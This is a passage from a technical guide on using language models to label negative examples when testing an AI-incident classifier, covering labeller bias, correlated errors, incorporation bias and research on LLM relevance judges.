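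Macalaba and Solatorio (2026) use a simple version of the second step in *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature*. Their prompt defines a valid dataset mention, and the model marks each candidate "keep" or "remove" and gives a reason.

Small changes to a prompt can make a labeller much stricter or more lenient. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues had nine models judge whether about 4,200 passages were relevant to a search query (*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, 2024). GPT-4 labelled 31% of them relevant when asked for an explanation, and 57% when asked how useful the passage would be for a report. Professional assessors had labelled 33% relevant.

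Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024) showed ChatGPT one ideal answer to each query before asking it to grade passages from 0 to 4. The example improved its agreement with human assessors, but ChatGPT gave the top grade to 222 of 917 passages, compared with the assessors' 23. The researchers suspect that the example caused these extra top grades.

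Repeating the prompt removes only the errors that vary between runs. If a labeller misses 5% of positives, a majority vote over three runs misses about 0.7% when the errors are independent, but still misses 5% when the labeller misreads the same articles each time. The fifth step is stricter than a majority vote because a single yes keeps an article out of the negatives.

The records in the last step can reveal errors unrelated to the model's judgement. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, used GPT-5 to label patients' records for sensitive diagnoses. They later found 29 patients labelled negative even though GPT-5 had quoted evidence of the diagnosis. Failed calls to the model had created duplicate records, and 24 of the labels should have been positive. A program that stores a missing answer as "no" will cause the same kind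 of mistake.

### What to do with the unsure cases

Dropping the articles labelled unsure makes the remaining labels more reliable but, like deleting borderline search passages, it also removes the negatives that the classifier is most likely to flag.

The 200 near misses in the last section illustrate the size of the effect. Of these, 168 were negative, and the classifier flagged 38 of the negatives (22.6%) with the original prompt. Suppose the labeller is unsure about 50 of the 200 and right about the rest. Suppose also that the 50 include 40 negatives, of which the classifier flagged 25, and 10 positives, of which it flagged 8.

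| What the team does with the 50 unsure articles | Articles counted as negative | Flagged | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them, or counts them all as positive | 128 | 13 | 10.2% |
| Counts them all as negative | 178 | 46 | 25.8% |
| Has a person label them | 168 | 38 | 22.6% |

Dropping a quarter of the articles more than halves the measured false positive rate. If nobody has time to read the 50 dropped articles, the team can report a range. The rate is lowest, at 13/145 or 9.0%, if the 33 flagged articles among them are all positive and the other 17 are all negative. It is highest, at 46/161 or 28.6%, if the 33 are all negative and the 17 are all positive. Reading the 50 articles would narrow this wide range and takes about four hours.

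Some teams instead drop any case in which the model assigned a low probability to its own answer. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this signal on four small open models that labelled search results. When the models chose between "relevant" and "non-relevant", their average confidence was above 95% for both right and wrong answers, so a cutoff would have removed few errors.

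Inconsistency was easier to detect. The researchers also asked the models which of two passages was better, then swapped the order and asked again. The models gave contradictory answers on 24% to 45% of pairs, and in about three quarters of those cases their confidence was above 95% both times. This is a reason to vary the order of the questions in the fourth step instead of relying on the model's stated confidence.

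### How many hidden positives end up among the negatives

Let a be the share of positives among the candidates, and let R and S be the labeller's recall and specificity. The labeller wrongly marks a share a(1 − R) of the candidates as negative and correctly marks a share (1 − a)S as negative. The share of its negative labels that are wrong is therefore:

w = a(1 − R) / (a(1 − R) + (1 − a)S)

Assume for now that the labeller and the classifier err independently, so that a positive the labeller misses is no harder than usual for the classifier, and a negative that the labeller gets right is no easier. The classifier then flags a share r (its recall) of the wrongly labelled articles and a share f (its true false positive rate) of the rest:

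measured false positive rate = (1 − w) f + w r = f + w(r − f)

Suppose the labeller has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and the team runs it on the whole pool. It misses 10 of the 200 hidden positives and correctly labels 19,305 of the 19,500 negatives, so 10 of its 19,315 negative labels are wrong. The classifier flags 9 of those 10 articles and 386 of the other 19,305, which gives an estimated false positive rate of 2.05%. The true rate is 2%, and counting the whole pool as negative gave 2.9%.

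The same labeller's negative labels are less reliable when many of the candidates are positive. About 30% of the World Bank candidates in the last section were positive. With 1,000 candidates of that kind, the labeller would miss 15 of the 300 positives and correctly label 693 of the 700 negatives. About 2.1% of its negative labels would then be wrong, and an actual false positive rate of 2% would be measured as 3.9%. The error is smaller if the classifier has a high false positive rate on such articles, because the error depends on the gap between r and f. An actual rate of 22.4% would be measured as 23.8%.

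The next table adds a strict labeller, which misses many positives, and a lenient one, which accepts many negatives. The last column uses the labeller for a different task, deciding how many of the 570 flagged pool articles are incident reports.

| Labeller's recall and specificity | Wrong negative labels in the pool | Measured false positive rate in the pool (true 2.0%) | Same, if 30% of candidates are positive | Measured precision within the pool (true 31.6%) |
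|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 99% | 10 of 19,315 | 2.05% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| 70% and 99% (strict) | 60 of 19,365 | 2.3% | 12.1% | 22.8% |
| 99% and 80% (lenient) | 2 of 15,602 | 2.01% | 2.5% | 44.9% |

The lenient labeller gives the cleanest negatives but the worst estimate of precision. When it wrongly labels a document as positive, the only effect on the set of negatives is to make it smaller. When the team uses it to check flagged articles, though, the same error counts a false alarm as a correct detection, so a labeller that is good enough for one of these tasks may be useless for the other.

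The team also needs to check the articles that a labeller marks positive before using them. The first labeller in the table marks 385 pool articles positive, but 195 of them are negative. The classifier flags 175 of the 385, or 45%, and a team that skipped the check could mistake this figure for the classifier's recall on hidden incidents.

The team can estimate the number of wrong negative labels without knowing S. It equals the number of hidden positives times 1 − R, and the third step of the procedure measures R. If the labeller accepts 285 of the 300 labelled positives, its recall is 95%, with an interval of about 92% to 97%. The capture-recapture range of 156 to 242 hidden positives then implies 8 to 12 wrong labels, or up to 20 if recall is about 92%. The team can subtract their effect with the formula above. The estimate assumes that the labeller finds unlisted incidents as easily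 as listed ones, the same doubtful assumption that affects the classifier's recall.

The method also makes the doubtful assumption that the two models' errors are independent. If both models wrongly accept the same borderline articles, those articles are left out of the negatives and the measured false positive rate is too low.

### The direction of a labeller's errors

Ronaghi and colleagues tested whether a language model trained on medical records would reveal patients' diagnoses. They had it write clinical notes and used GPT-5 to decide whether each note disclosed a given condition, such as depression or HIV. A person then labelled 300 of the notes without seeing GPT-5's answers. GPT-5 had marked 51 of them positive, and 19 of those were wrong (37%). It had missed none of the 32 true positives, although with so few cases its real miss rate could be as high as 11%.

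In 15 of the 19 errors, GPT-5 had quoted only symptoms. The prompt told it to count symptoms attributed to the patient as positive and warned, "Do not use "ambiguous" as a default for uncertainty." The person was told to ask whether the note described the patient as having the diagnosis. The errors therefore came at least partly from a prompt that was broader than the definition, and clearer wording might have prevented many of them. Ronaghi and colleagues could identify the pattern because GPT-5 had listed its evidence by type. For the model-written notes, they then rechecked all 1,084 positive labels based on symptoms alone and changed 890 to negative.

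A labeller with this profile would be a poor judge of precision but a good source of negatives, since all 249 notes that GPT-5 did not mark positive were in fact negative. "Not relevant" labels were also more reliable in the experiment by Alaofi and colleagues. For the best models, 82% to 98% of these labels matched the professional assessors' judgements, compared with 39% to 69% of the "relevant" labels. This gap is partly because two thirds of the passages were irrelevant, but most of the models also labelled far more passages relevant than the assessors did.

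Command-R+, a model from Cohere, produced the purest negatives. With the simplest prompt, 98% of the passages it called irrelevant were irrelevant, but it called 84% of all passages relevant. These figures imply that it recognised only about 23% of the truly irrelevant passages. A test set built from its negatives would leave out the other 77%, which are unlikely to be the easy ones. With the same prompt, GPT-4o recognised about 85% of the irrelevant passages but missed a third of the relevant ones, so 16% of its negatives were actually relevant.

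Alaofi and colleagues noticed that passages wrongly called relevant often contained the query's words without answering it. When they inserted query words into random or irrelevant passages, many models were more likely to call them relevant. In the worked example, this error is most likely for an article about an AI company's annual results that mentions a crash and an injury in passing. Yu and colleagues found that the four models gave passages lower grades after another model had shortened them without changing their meaning. A labeller that did this would put too many short articles among the negatives, and a classifier could then use length as a shortcut.

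However, other labellers are too strict. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested models on Wikipedia articles that people had judged for relevance to 120 queries. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, accepted 90% to 94% of the relevant articles, but GPT-4.1-mini accepted only 61% to 72%, and GPT-4o-mini 57% to 64%. Among irrelevant articles, all three made the most mistakes on those that search engines had ranked near the top. On the 2009 queries, GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected 81% of the irrelevant articles ranked in the top 100 and 90% of those ranked from 700 to 800. Llama-3.1-8B rejected only 30% of those in the top 100. Its false positives were only weakly related to the number of query words in the article, contrary to the pattern that Alaofi and colleagues describe.

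If a strict labeller had GPT-4o-mini's rates on the top 100 and 30% of the candidates were positive, about 19% of its negative labels would be wrong. A classifier whose actual false positive rate was 2% would then appear to have a rate of 18%. These models are small, and stronger ones may do better, but they could be too strict or too lenient, so the team has to measure its own labeller with its own prompt.

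### Filling gaps in search tests

The closest experiments come from research on search engines. In a typical test, several engines answer the same queries, and people judge the documents that each engine ranked highest. As in MS MARCO, every other document counts as irrelevant by default, so a new engine gets no credit for finding a relevant document that nobody has judged. In 2024 two groups tested whether LLMs could fix this.

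Both groups asked whether the LLM's labels put search engines in the same order as human labels. A common measure of this is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of engines, and count the pairs that the two rankings put in the same order (C) and in the opposite order (D). If there are no ties:

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and reversed rankings have a tau of −1. With 36 engines there are 630 pairs, so a tau of 0.87 means that the two rankings order about 41 pairs differently. For comparison, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) cites an older test in which two independent sets of human labels gave a tau of 0.90, and suggests this as the minimum for replacing human labels.

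Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, took three fully judged test sets from TREC, an annual series of search evaluations. They deleted up to 90% of the judgments for documents that people had graded as at least related to the query, then had an LLM grade those documents from 0 to 3, using a prompt with two examples of each grade. With only 10% of these judgments left, the average tau was 0.92 for GPT-3.5 and 0.87 for Vicuña-7B, a small open model. Counting the missing documents as irrelevant gave a tau between 0.51 and 0.72. Prompts without examples worked about as well on average, but their results varied much more between trials.

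This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers deleted only judgments of documents that were at least partly relevant. A model that called every document relevant could therefore have been wrong only about how relevant each one was. The experiment shows that LLMs can recover missing positives, but not how often they label irrelevant documents as relevant.

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues ran a more realistic test on 28 conversational search systems. For each system, they deleted the human judgments of documents that only it had found, then had an LLM fill the gaps. When ChatGPT filled them, the more gaps a system had, the further it moved from its rank under human labels. ChatGPT tends to grade documents higher than people do, so a system with many gaps gained an advantage over systems that people had judged. The researchers warn that a different LLM could penalise new systems instead.

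ChatGPT did better when it relabelled every document. Tau was then between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the measure of search quality, even though ChatGPT agreed poorly with human labels on individual documents (a kappa of 0.27). Abbasiantaeb and colleagues therefore recommend relabelling the whole set instead of only the missing part. Llama-3 placed new systems close to their original rank however many gaps they had. The researchers attribute this to better agreement with human labels, but they name the version without extra training for this test. That version's kappa was only 0.13 in their own comparison, against 0.54 for ChatGPT, so the explanation is doubtful.

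The two studies differ mainly in which judgments were missing. Upadhyay and colleagues deleted judgments at random, so the model's leniency affected all the search engines in roughly the same way. In the other study, only the new system had missing judgments, so only that system benefited from the leniency.

The same thing can happen when a team compares two prompts. Suppose people have read all 570 pool articles that the original prompt flagged and found 180 incident reports. A new prompt also flags 570 articles, including 180 reports. The two prompts share only 300 articles, which include 120 of the reports. An LLM labels the new prompt's other 270 articles, which contain 60 reports. If its recall is 95% and its specificity 80%, it marks 99 of them as reports. The new prompt then has a measured precision of 219/570, or 38.4%, against 31.6% for the original, although the two are equally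 good. If the LLM had labelled all the articles for both prompts, each would have scored 43.7%, which overstates their precision but keeps the comparison fair.

### Newer results on ranking and absolute scores

Later work has mostly confirmed that LLM labels rank search engines well. Arabzadeh and Clarke used GPT-4o to label three TREC test sets by several methods. Yes-or-no labels gave a tau of 0.87 to 0.92, and grades from 0 to 3 gave 0.89 to 0.92. Some methods that break each query into smaller questions fell below 0.75 on some test sets.

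However, tau can be high across many engines even when LLM labels do poorly at ranking engines of similar quality. Saha and colleagues cite an experiment in which tau fell to about 0.51 when researchers ranked only the 20 best systems. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a large comparison in which LLM and human labels ranked systems similarly overall but agreed less on individual queries. The incident team has the equivalent of a single query, so its labelling errors cannot average out across queries.

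Whether LLM labels are good enough also depends on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a specialised Brazilian Portuguese search dataset, found that LLMs labelled too many documents as relevant. The labels could still be used to compare systems on measures that reward placing relevant documents near the top of the list, but they were inadequate for precision and recall among the first ten results. Asking the model for a rationale made the rankings more stable but did not remove the bias. This bias is a problem for classifier evaluation, which depends on precision and recall.

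A ranking can also be nearly right when the scores are badly wrong, which matters to a team reporting a false positive rate because it needs the value itself to be right. Upadhyay and colleagues deleted 90% of the relevant judgments from a newer test set and used language models to fill the gaps. On a measure of the top ten results, BM25, a standard search method, scored 0.263 with the original labels, 0.272 with gaps filled by GPT-3.5, and 0.155 with gaps filled by Vicuña. Vicuña's labels understated the score by 41%, even though its tau on the other test sets was 0.87.

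Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, propose replacing the general-purpose labeller with a small model trained for each query. They adjusted an existing search-ranking model using one assessor's judgments for each query. About 128 judgments were enough to rank systems better than treating unjudged documents as irrelevant, and this advantage was largest when few documents had been judged. The method was also more reliable than prompting an LLM.

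For the incident team, this would mean training one small model on 128 articles that a person has labelled. In the experiments, only about 16 of the 128 were relevant, so the method needs over 100 checked negatives before it can produce more. A team with no negatives would first have to read and label some articles. On a collection unlike the original ranking model's training data, only 70% to 75% of the documents that these small models called relevant actually were.

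### Repairing the labels without reading every article

Two recent methods try to correct an LLM's labels with little human work. Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, use the LLM's answers only as a starting point:

1. The LLM labels the corpus, splitting it into a probable-positive set and a probable-negative set.
2. The team estimates the share of true positives in each set from 50 labelled examples.
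3. It trains a separate classifier on the two sets, using those shares to allow for the wrong labels.
4. The new classifier relabels the whole corpus, and the process repeats, five times in the experiments.

The third step relies on the same mixture reasoning as the formulas for positive and unlabelled data. Let p and n be the shares of true positives in the two sets. The classifier's average error, calculated as if every article were positive, is A in the probable-positive set and B in the probable-negative set. Each average mixes the error on true positives, x, with the value for true negatives, y:

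A = p x + (1 − p) y

B = n x + (1 − n) y

Solving these equations gives x = ((1 − n)A − (1 − p)B) / (p − n) and y = (pB − nA) / (p − n). Training can then minimise the error on true positives and true negatives, even though nobody knows which articles are positive.

The method improved on the LLM's original labels in tests on fake news, Romanian satire, patents and protein data, among others. On the patent and protein tasks, GPT-4o's labels got worse when it tried to correct its own answers, but the iterative method improved them. Asano and colleagues warn that the method breaks down when p and n are nearly equal, because the formulas divide by their difference. It brought little improvement in one test where the initial accuracy was about 60%, though it worked in another where the initial accuracy was about 55%.

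The incident team would have trouble with the second step. In the worked pool, the 95%-recall labeller gives a p of 49% and an n of 0.05%. Fifty articles drawn at random from the pool would contain, on average, half a positive. Fifty drawn from the probable-negative set would almost certainly contain none, and that would show only that n is below about 7%. The equations also assume that x is the same in both sets, which requires the positives the LLM missed to be typical of all positives. If the LLM mainly misses obscure local incidents, the new classifier may learn to miss them too.

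PUAudit, the second method, treats the LLM's correct answers as the positives in a positive-unlabelled problem. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an LLM that picks the better of two chatbot answers. People have confirmed some of the LLM's choices, and the rest may be right or wrong. PUAudit represents each choice as the direction from the losing answer to the winning one in embedding space. It then finds the unconfirmed choices whose directions best match those of the confirmed ones.

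The method uses partial optimal transport, which finds the closest overall pairing between two sets of points while leaving some unpaired. A held-out sample of human judgments gives an estimate of how often the LLM is right, and the method pairs that share of the points. It then scores each unconfirmed choice by how strongly it matches and reverses any that score below half the maximum.

With Mistral-7B as the judge, the method raised agreement with people on all six types of question, by 8 to 26 points. The largest gain was from 38% to 63%, which still left more than a third of the choices wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B, agreement rose by 2 to 7 points on four types and fell slightly on the other two. With Llemma-7B, only three types had enough data, and agreement on one of them fell by 12 points. The method therefore helps most when the judge is poor, and it can make labels worse when they were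 better to begin with.

Its guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The confirmed choices must be correct, all good choices must point in roughly the same direction, and bad choices must differ from them by a clear margin. The share chosen for pairing must not exceed the true share of correct choices. The study did not apply the method to document labels, where the margin would be hard to achieve because hard negatives resemble positives. A method that judges labels by closeness would probably relabel an article about an AI lawsuit as an incident report, and an unusual incident as a negative.

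## When the model that labels the negatives is the model being tested

The calculations in the last section assumed that the labeller and the classifier under test make their mistakes independently. But two language models that read the same article against the same definition may well make the same mistake. The test is then circular, because the reference labels depend on the classifier being tested or share its errors. If the same model does both jobs with the same prompt, the test cannot find any false alarms.

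### What a labeller can share with the classifier

Both models may misread the category in the same way, for instance by treating every lawsuit over AI as an incident because somebody alleges harm. They may also lack the same context. If the corpus keeps only the first 300 words of each article, neither model receives a later paragraph in which investigators blame a human driver. Their training data may also overlap, and may include early commentary that called a crash an AI failure but not the later correction.

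How much they share depends on who or what does the labelling:

| Who labels the articles | What the labeller is likely to share with the classifier |
|---|---|
| The same model with the same prompt | Everything except random variation between runs |
| The same model with another prompt | Training data, habits of reading and missing text, plus the wording of the definition if the new prompt copies it |
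| Another model from the same developer | Much of the training data and training method, and missing text |
| Another developer's model | Much of the public web text used in training, and missing text |
| A person who sees the classifier's answer | The answer itself, which the person may accept without reading closely |
| A person who does not see it | The team's definition, and missing text |

Random variation between runs does little to help. Suppose the team runs its classifier over the pool twice and uses the second set of answers as labels. If the second run repeats 95% of the first run's flags and flags the same number of articles, the first run flagged only 29 of the 19,130 articles that the second run rejects. The resulting false positive rate of 0.15% measures only the model's consistency. Nine of those 29 articles are actually incident reports.

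Seeing the answer before labelling can bias a person's judgment. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this as diagnostic review bias, in which someone who knows that a patient's test was positive may search the reference examination more carefully for signs of disease. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) notes that people also tend to trust a computer's answer more than they should. A person who has not seen the answer is the most independent labeller available, but will still misjudge an article if the decisive paragraph is missing.

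### How shared errors change the scores

The main labeller in the last section has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%, so it misses 10 of the 200 hidden positives and wrongly labels 195 of the 19,500 negatives as positive. The classifier wrongly flags 390 of those negatives. The measured false positive rate depends mostly on how many negatives both get wrong.

If the errors are independent, only about four are, and the measured rate is the 2.05% calculated in the last section, which is slightly too high because the labeller missed some incident reports.

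Now suppose that the classifier makes every mistake that the labeller makes. The 195 articles that the labeller wrongly accepts are then among the classifier's 390 false alarms, so half of the false alarms disappear from the set of negatives. The classifier also rejects the 10 incident reports that the labeller misses, so they add no apparent false alarms. The measured false-alarm rate is 195 of the labeller's 19,315 negative labels, or 1.0%.

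Real pairs of models probably fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of pairs of models on a different labelling task. If the labeller and the classifier had that correlation on both the negatives and the hidden positives, they would share about 110 false alarms:

| Relation between the two sets of errors | False alarms that the labeller also accepts | Measured false positive rate (true 2.0%) | Measured precision within the pool (true 31.6%) |
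|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 of 390 | 2.05% | 30.7% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 110 of 390 | 1.5% | 50.2% |
| All the labeller's errors are also the classifier's | 195 of 390 | 1.0% | 65.8% |
| Same model and prompt, same answers | 390 of 390 | 0% | 100% |

When the labeller and the classifier make the same error, the classifier's mistake goes uncounted, and when only the labeller is wrong, a correct classification is counted as a mistake. Labelling errors affect measured precision more than the measured false positive rate, as they did with the lenient labeller in the last section.

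The damage has a limit. Let f and g be the shares of negatives that the classifier and the labeller wrongly accept, and h the share that both accept. Ignoring the few positives that the labeller misses:

measured false positive rate = (f − h) / (1 − g)

If the errors are independent, h is f × g and the formula gives f, the true rate. Since h cannot be larger than g, a labeller that accepts very few negatives as positives cannot remove many false alarms from the count. If the labeller's specificity were 99.8% instead of 99%, the measured rate would be 1.8% even if the classifier shared all the labeller's errors. Precision within the pool would be 38.4%.

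Shared errors can also distort a comparison between classifiers. Suppose the labeller comes from the same developer as the classifier, and the classifier makes all of the labeller's errors too, as in the third row. A rival classifier from another developer also has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, but its errors are independent of the labeller's. The measured false positive rate is 2.05% for the rival and 1.0% for the first classifier, so the team would conclude that the rival raises about twice as many false alarms, although the two are equally good.

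### Incorporation bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. They test a new diagnostic method against a reference standard, such as an autopsy or an expert's diagnosis, and the bias arises when the new test's result helps to decide who counts as ill. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain that this makes both sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity look better than they are. The Catalog of Bias, an online reference, gives the example of studies of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer in which the PSA result was one of the criteria for diagnosing cancer.

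The link can be less obvious. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a blood test for heart failure, in which two cardiologists decided which patients had the condition. They had seen the chest X-rays but not the blood test results. Of the other signs the study evaluated, an enlarged heart on the X-ray predicted heart failure best, but this shows only that the cardiologists relied on the X-rays.

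Their clearest numerical example uses a reference that doesn't include the test but shares its errors, much like a labeller from another developer. Of 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 had whooping cough. Growing the bacteria in a laboratory, the traditional method, identified only eight of them. A newer genetic test called PCR identified 10, a true sensitivity of 37%. Measured against the laboratory culture, PCR's sensitivity appeared to be 62.5%, because it found five of the culture's eight cases. PCR was also more likely to miss the patients whom the culture missed, and counting them as healthy hid most of its failures.

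The culture's errors also made some of PCR's correct results look like mistakes. The other five patients whom PCR identified were ill, but they counted as false positives. PCR's specificity therefore seemed to be 199/204, or 97.5%, although the researchers had good evidence that it was 100%.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses made-up numbers to isolate the effect of correlated errors. It compares a test that detects 80% of cases with a reference that detects half of them and never gives a false positive. The measured sensitivity is the correct 80% if the errors are independent, but 96% if they have a correlation of 0.4 among ill patients. The measured specificity is 82% with independent errors and 84% with correlated ones. Both are below the true value, which the figures imply is 90%, because the reference wrongly counts half of the ill patients as healthy.

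Knowing the direction of the bias makes a flawed study more useful. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) discusses a study of scans for detecting blocked brain shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The study judged the scans against the surgeon's decision to operate, and surgeons had almost certainly looked at the scans. The scans still performed badly, and their real accuracy must be even lower, so the conclusion stands. Worster and Carpenter say that the bias really matters when the results look excellent. Similarly, if a labeller from the classifier's own family misses few positives, and the false positive rate measured with its labels is 20%, the team can be fairly sure that the classifier has a problem. The team could learn very little from a rate of 0.5% measured with the same labeller.

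Having a better reference for only some of the cases can introduce a bias of its own. In *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies*, Karch and colleagues simulated the evaluation of a protein test for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. Autopsy gives a definite diagnosis, but few patients have one. The usual alternative is to diagnose living patients by criteria that include the protein test itself. Using autopsies where they existed and the criteria elsewhere gave valid estimates of specificity, but sensitivity was best estimated from the autopsied patients alone. A team with human labels for some articles and model labels for the rest is in a similar position, so it should calculate each score on the human-labelled articles as well as on the whole set.

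### Evidence that language models share errors

The most direct test of a model judging another model's decisions comes from search. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) used 97 queries from TREC, the series of search evaluations described earlier, for which people had already graded passages. A standard search method found 100 passages for each query, and seven systems based on language models reordered them. The researchers also built a "perfect" ranking by sorting the passages by their human grades. Several versions of Google's Gemini model then graded the passages, and the researchers used those grades to score every ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores for rankings that put the best passages near the top.

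On the 2019 queries, the perfect ranking scored 0.892 with human grades, and the best of the seven systems scored 0.747. With grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro, that system scored 0.947 and the perfect ranking only 0.864. All seven systems scored higher than the perfect ranking with Gemini's grades in both years of the data.

Gemini was not necessarily wrong, because the perfect ranking is perfect only by the original assessors' grades, and a second group of people would also have given it a less than perfect score. But if Gemini had differed from the assessors at random, the perfect ranking should still have beaten systems that put many passages in the wrong order. The seven systems must share something with Gemini that the human grades lack, either an error or a different standard of relevance. All seven used models from Google, so the experiment can't show how much of this similarity came from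 having the same developer.

The result transfers well to labelling incident reports, because there too one model judges texts that people wrote and another model checks it by making the same kind of judgement.

Other research measures how much the errors of models from different developers overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined results for 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that models often gave the same wrong answer. Sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement on wrong answers by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller one. More accurate models also had more similar errors. These figures do not carry over directly to yes-or-no labels, because two models that both get such a label wrong always agree. The relevant measure for a team with yes-or-no labels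 is how often both models are wrong about the same article.

Kohli measured how often models make mistakes on the same items. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority answer of 100 people per pair. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

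To summarise the overlap, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of independent votes. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine models were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so a very large panel of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for nine independent judges. On two other sets of sentence pairs and a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the effective number of independent models was between 2.0 and 2.5.

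The task exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the sentence pairs came from a collection built to study human disagreement. On an ambiguous pair, a shared error may be a reasonable reading that most of the 100 people did not choose. However, the effective number was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Errors on incident reports could overlap more or less, since the classifier in the worked example is wrong far less often, so the 0.39 is best treated as a rough guide to how large the effect might be.

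### Why self-preference is a different problem

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models also favour their own writing when they grade it. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so the quality of the answer could not explain a difference. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other models did, and all eight favoured their own.

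The effect also appears between models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Much of this seems to come from familiarity, as the judges could predict their own family's text more easily, and allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

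These findings concern text written by the model itself or a related model. A labeller in the incident project reads articles by journalists, so it has no writing of its own to prefer. The closest experiment to yes-or-no labelling is in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and then all ten rated the selections on a seven-point scale. The ingredients were already written, so the selections reflected a model's choices but not its style. Eight models gave ratings that varied enough to be useful. Among these, self-preference almost vanished once the researchers controlled for how good each selection was and how strict each judge was.

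However, this does not mean that the models' judgements were independent. The researchers estimated the quality of each model's selections from all the judges' ratings, so a preference that all the models shared would have counted as quality. In the labelling task, shared preferences produce shared errors.

Chae and colleagues also told the judges where each selection supposedly came from. Calling it "your own selection" rather than another language model's raised the average rating by about 0.4 points, whether or not the description was true. This is another reason to keep the classifier's answer out of the labeller's prompt.

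Self-preference could still matter if the test set includes negatives that an LLM edited or wrote, or if many articles in the corpus are partly AI-written. The evidence is mixed. Balog and colleagues had a Gemini model rewrite 4,000 passages, and another Gemini model did not rate the rewrites as more relevant than the originals.

### Whether LLM labels can serve as ground truth

Defenders of LLM labels usually claim only that the labels are good enough to compare systems. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, report that recent methods regularly rank search engines in nearly the same order as human labels do, with a tau above 0.9. Agreement on individual documents is much lower, with a kappa of about 0.40. Similarly, *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) collected 42 sets of LLM labels for the same search results and found that many preserved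 the order of the search engines, but their absolute scores differed.

Balog and colleagues note that Microsoft's search engine Bing has used LLM labels since late 2022, and that its researchers found them more accurate than labels from outside contractors. But Bing's staff regularly check the labels against those of trained assessors, so people still decide whether the model is right.

Soboroff, who works at the US agency that runs TREC, argues that LLMs should not create the answer key. Finding relevant documents and judging their relevance are the same task, so a model that judged well enough to write the key could do the searching itself. A system also loses points for disagreeing with the key even when the system is right, so the test can't show that a system is better than the model that wrote the key.

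In the worked example, using the original classifier's answers as labels for the pool would make a perfect new classifier score worse than the original. The new classifier flags all 200 hidden incident reports and nothing else, but 20 of those reports are labelled negative because the original missed them. This gives the new classifier a false positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of 90%. Its recall is only 180/570, or 32%, because the original's 390 false alarms are labelled positive. The original gets a false positive rate of 0%, with precision and recall both at 100%.

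Soboroff had seen something similar in an experiment published in 2001. He and his colleagues picked documents at random from those the competing search engines had found, treated them as the relevant ones, and scored the engines against them. The best engines scored as badly as the worst. Other researchers later explained that engines scored well under this method mostly by returning what the others returned, whereas the best engines were good partly because they found documents the others missed.

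One reply is that the labeller may be too expensive to use as the classifier, or may have information that the classifier lacks. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) raised both possibilities and also warned about circularity. Soboroff accepts the point about information. For example, a model trained on human judgements of the same queries could fairly assess systems without that training. The cost argument also seems reasonable for the incident team, which might use a cheap model to screen millions of articles and a costly one to label 1,000. But cost only explains why the team doesn't use the better model for everything, and doesn't make the two models' errors independent.

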